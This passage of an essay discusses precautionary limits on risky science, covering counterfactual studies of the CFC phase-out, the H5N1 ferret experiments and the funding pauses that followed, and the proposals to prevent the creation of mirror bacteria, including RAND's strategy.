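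CFCs are also a rare case in which scientists have estimated the effects of inaction. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 per cent a year. It uses a computer model that links atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The Antarctic hole had become a year-round loss at both poles. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed within about five years. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

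According to Willi and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency has used modelling to estimate that the Protocol will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. The estimate covers the period to 2165, so the prevented deaths average about 9,000 a year.

These differences are between the treaty and a world that never regulates. In that world, production grows at 3 per cent a year and by 2065 is ten times what it was in 1987, while governments do nothing for decades as the ozone disappears. They would almost certainly have acted at some point. If they had started in 1997, production would have been about a third higher than in 1987 and the air would have held another decade's emissions, which is serious but far from losing two-thirds of the ozone layer. The simulation is best read as an estimate of the value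 of acting at some point, rather than of acting in 1987.

Willi and colleagues come closer to estimating the harm done by delay by asking what the world could have achieved if it had started cutting CFCs in 1975. They assume that manufacturers worldwide could have removed 97 per cent of the CFCs used in spray cans, which by itself would have cut total CFC sales by more than half. Better maintenance of equipment would have cut the remaining production by a quarter. They also replace some refrigerants with HCFC-22, a related gas that companies already made. It does about a thirtieth as much damage to ozone as the worst CFC. With these changes, the ozone layer would have been less depleted, the Antarctic hole smaller and the recovery earlier.

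Delay was harmful because CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long. CFC-12, the usual propellant in spray cans, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so about 61 per cent (e^(−51/102)) of the CFC-12 released in 1975 is still in the air in 2026.

Willi and colleagues' scenario may overstate what was possible in 1975. Some of the evidence that companies could have switched comes from after the Montreal Protocol. Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a substitute for a cleaning solvent in January 1988, after a year's research. This shows how fast engineers can work when a ban is coming, but governments could not have known that in 1975, and nobody could estimate the cost of replacing CFCs without knowing what the replacements would be. Willi and colleagues acknowledge that the path governments took was not unreasonable. Even experts misjudged what was possible. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's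 co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it did.

One advantage of limiting products rather than research is that governments can ban a harmful ingredient without banning the product, as they did with the CFCs in refrigerators. In hindsight, Willi and colleagues write, the change was so cheap that few consumers noticed it. It also had a climate benefit that few people had in mind in 1974. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Montreal Protocol reduced warming emissions by about five times as much as full compliance with the first round of the Kyoto climate treaty would have.

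### Influenza after the result exists

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread from one person to another. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air did not die, so nobody could say how dangerous the viruses would be to people.

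Both viruses already existed by the time anyone tried to restrain this work. That December an American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended to a year. In March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals had published both in full by June.

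The pause delayed further experiments while governments wrote rules for funding and safety, and the dispute held up publication by some months. The pause could not keep the result secret, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. Other virologists knew that it could be done, which is often the most useful thing to learn about a difficult experiment. Two laboratories had also reached the result by different methods at about the same time, so stopping only one of them would probably not have delayed it for long.

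The second pause followed a series of accidents in American government laboratories in 2014. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one laboratory sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more deadly in mammals. This time researchers who wanted federal money had to comply, but the rule did not apply to work funded from elsewhere. It lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. Only a handful of projects went through that review.

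Officials had time in those three years to commission a long risk assessment, but experts still disagreed widely. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that the true figure for work like his was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Waiting could not settle this part of the argument, because past accidents show how often workers infect themselves but not how often a virus that no one has ever caught would spread, and no one could responsibly run an experiment to find out.

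American policy changed again in 2025. On 5 May, the day before a stricter review system was due to start, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. He suspended the funding elsewhere until officials could write a new policy, but they missed their 120-day deadline. The order came nearly fourteen years after the ferret experiments. It can stop laboratories that depend on federal money from making more viruses of this kind, but it cannot undo the publication of the methods in 2012.

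### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some of these would be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of these reversed molecules.

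In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, and set out the evidence in a 299-page report. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could use less of the available food, but the scientists thought a hardy one might still live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, spread through soil and water, and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They wanted funders to refuse projects to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety appeared, while work on separate mirror molecules continued.

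The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. RBC-Ukraine's news report *Дзеркальне життя* gives 10 to 30 years. That lead time is close to the fifteen-year test and much longer than any at Asilomar. Although the warning came early, it did not go against scientific opinion, because Nobel laureates and leading synthetic biologists helped write it.

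By autumn 2026 there were many proposals but few rules. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report, describes a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and an international conference in Singapore on 28 September. It also reports that *The Economist* wanted countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms, to monitor orders for unusual biochemical ingredients, and to restrict AI systems that could help. The Straits Times supports screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. RBC-Ukraine reports that American government documents on high-risk research now mention mirror organisms, which may mean limits are coming. But RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

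The most ambitious plan is RAND's *Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, which aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating a mirror organism. RAND rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harm as it appears, because containment might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND wants the United States to begin with the other scientific powers, above all China, and to share research and risk assessments with them openly so that they draw the same conclusion. The physicists of 1939, by contrast, wanted to keep results from a rival. RAND considers secrecy unworkable for mirror life because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

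Some researchers think such limits are premature. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared them to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference from ordinary biology. KZ24 reports that, according to British government advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Limits written now may also restrict the wrong work, since no one knows which route to a mirror cell would succeed.

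The weight these objections deserve depends on which step the limit applies to. A promise not to build a complete mirror bacterium takes almost nothing from anyone today, because no one can build one. Such a promise will be harder to obtain once laboratories have spent years and large grants getting close, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

Limits on earlier steps are harder to judge, and the hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. It could make mirror proteins for medicine cheaply, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. As an invented example, suppose a mirror bacterium would kill a billion people and banning mirror ribosomes lowers the chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The ban then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so it does more harm than good if the medicines would have saved 20,000. If the ban instead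 lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, it saves five times as many people as the medicines would, but nobody can estimate the risk anywhere near precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty without making the organism. For example, they can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, or how well ordinary bacteria grow on food without handedness. If such tests showed that the immune system copes well, the case for a ban would weaken. But they cannot settle the question, because that would require making the organism, which the scientists want to prevent. Officials therefore cannot rely on the kind of evidence that gave them a reason to relax the rules after Asilomar, which came from years of harmless experiments.

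RAND's researchers also argue that there are few reliable early warning signs, so governments cannot wait for one before tightening the rules. This may be too pessimistic. Another RAND team is mapping the technical steps towards mirror life, and one of them, a working mirror ribosome, would be easy to notice if its makers published it. Governments could agree now on how to respond to such an announcement. Waiting for it before tightening the rules would postpone the loss of useful research, but would fail if a laboratory kept its result secret.

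If no mirror bacterium exists in 2045, it will be hard to tell whether the warning prevented one or the task was too difficult. One effect is already visible, as several of the scientists who signed the warning had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal and gave it up after studying the danger. They were among the people best able to make one. Others could still take their place, since some laboratories have said they want to build a viable mirror cell.
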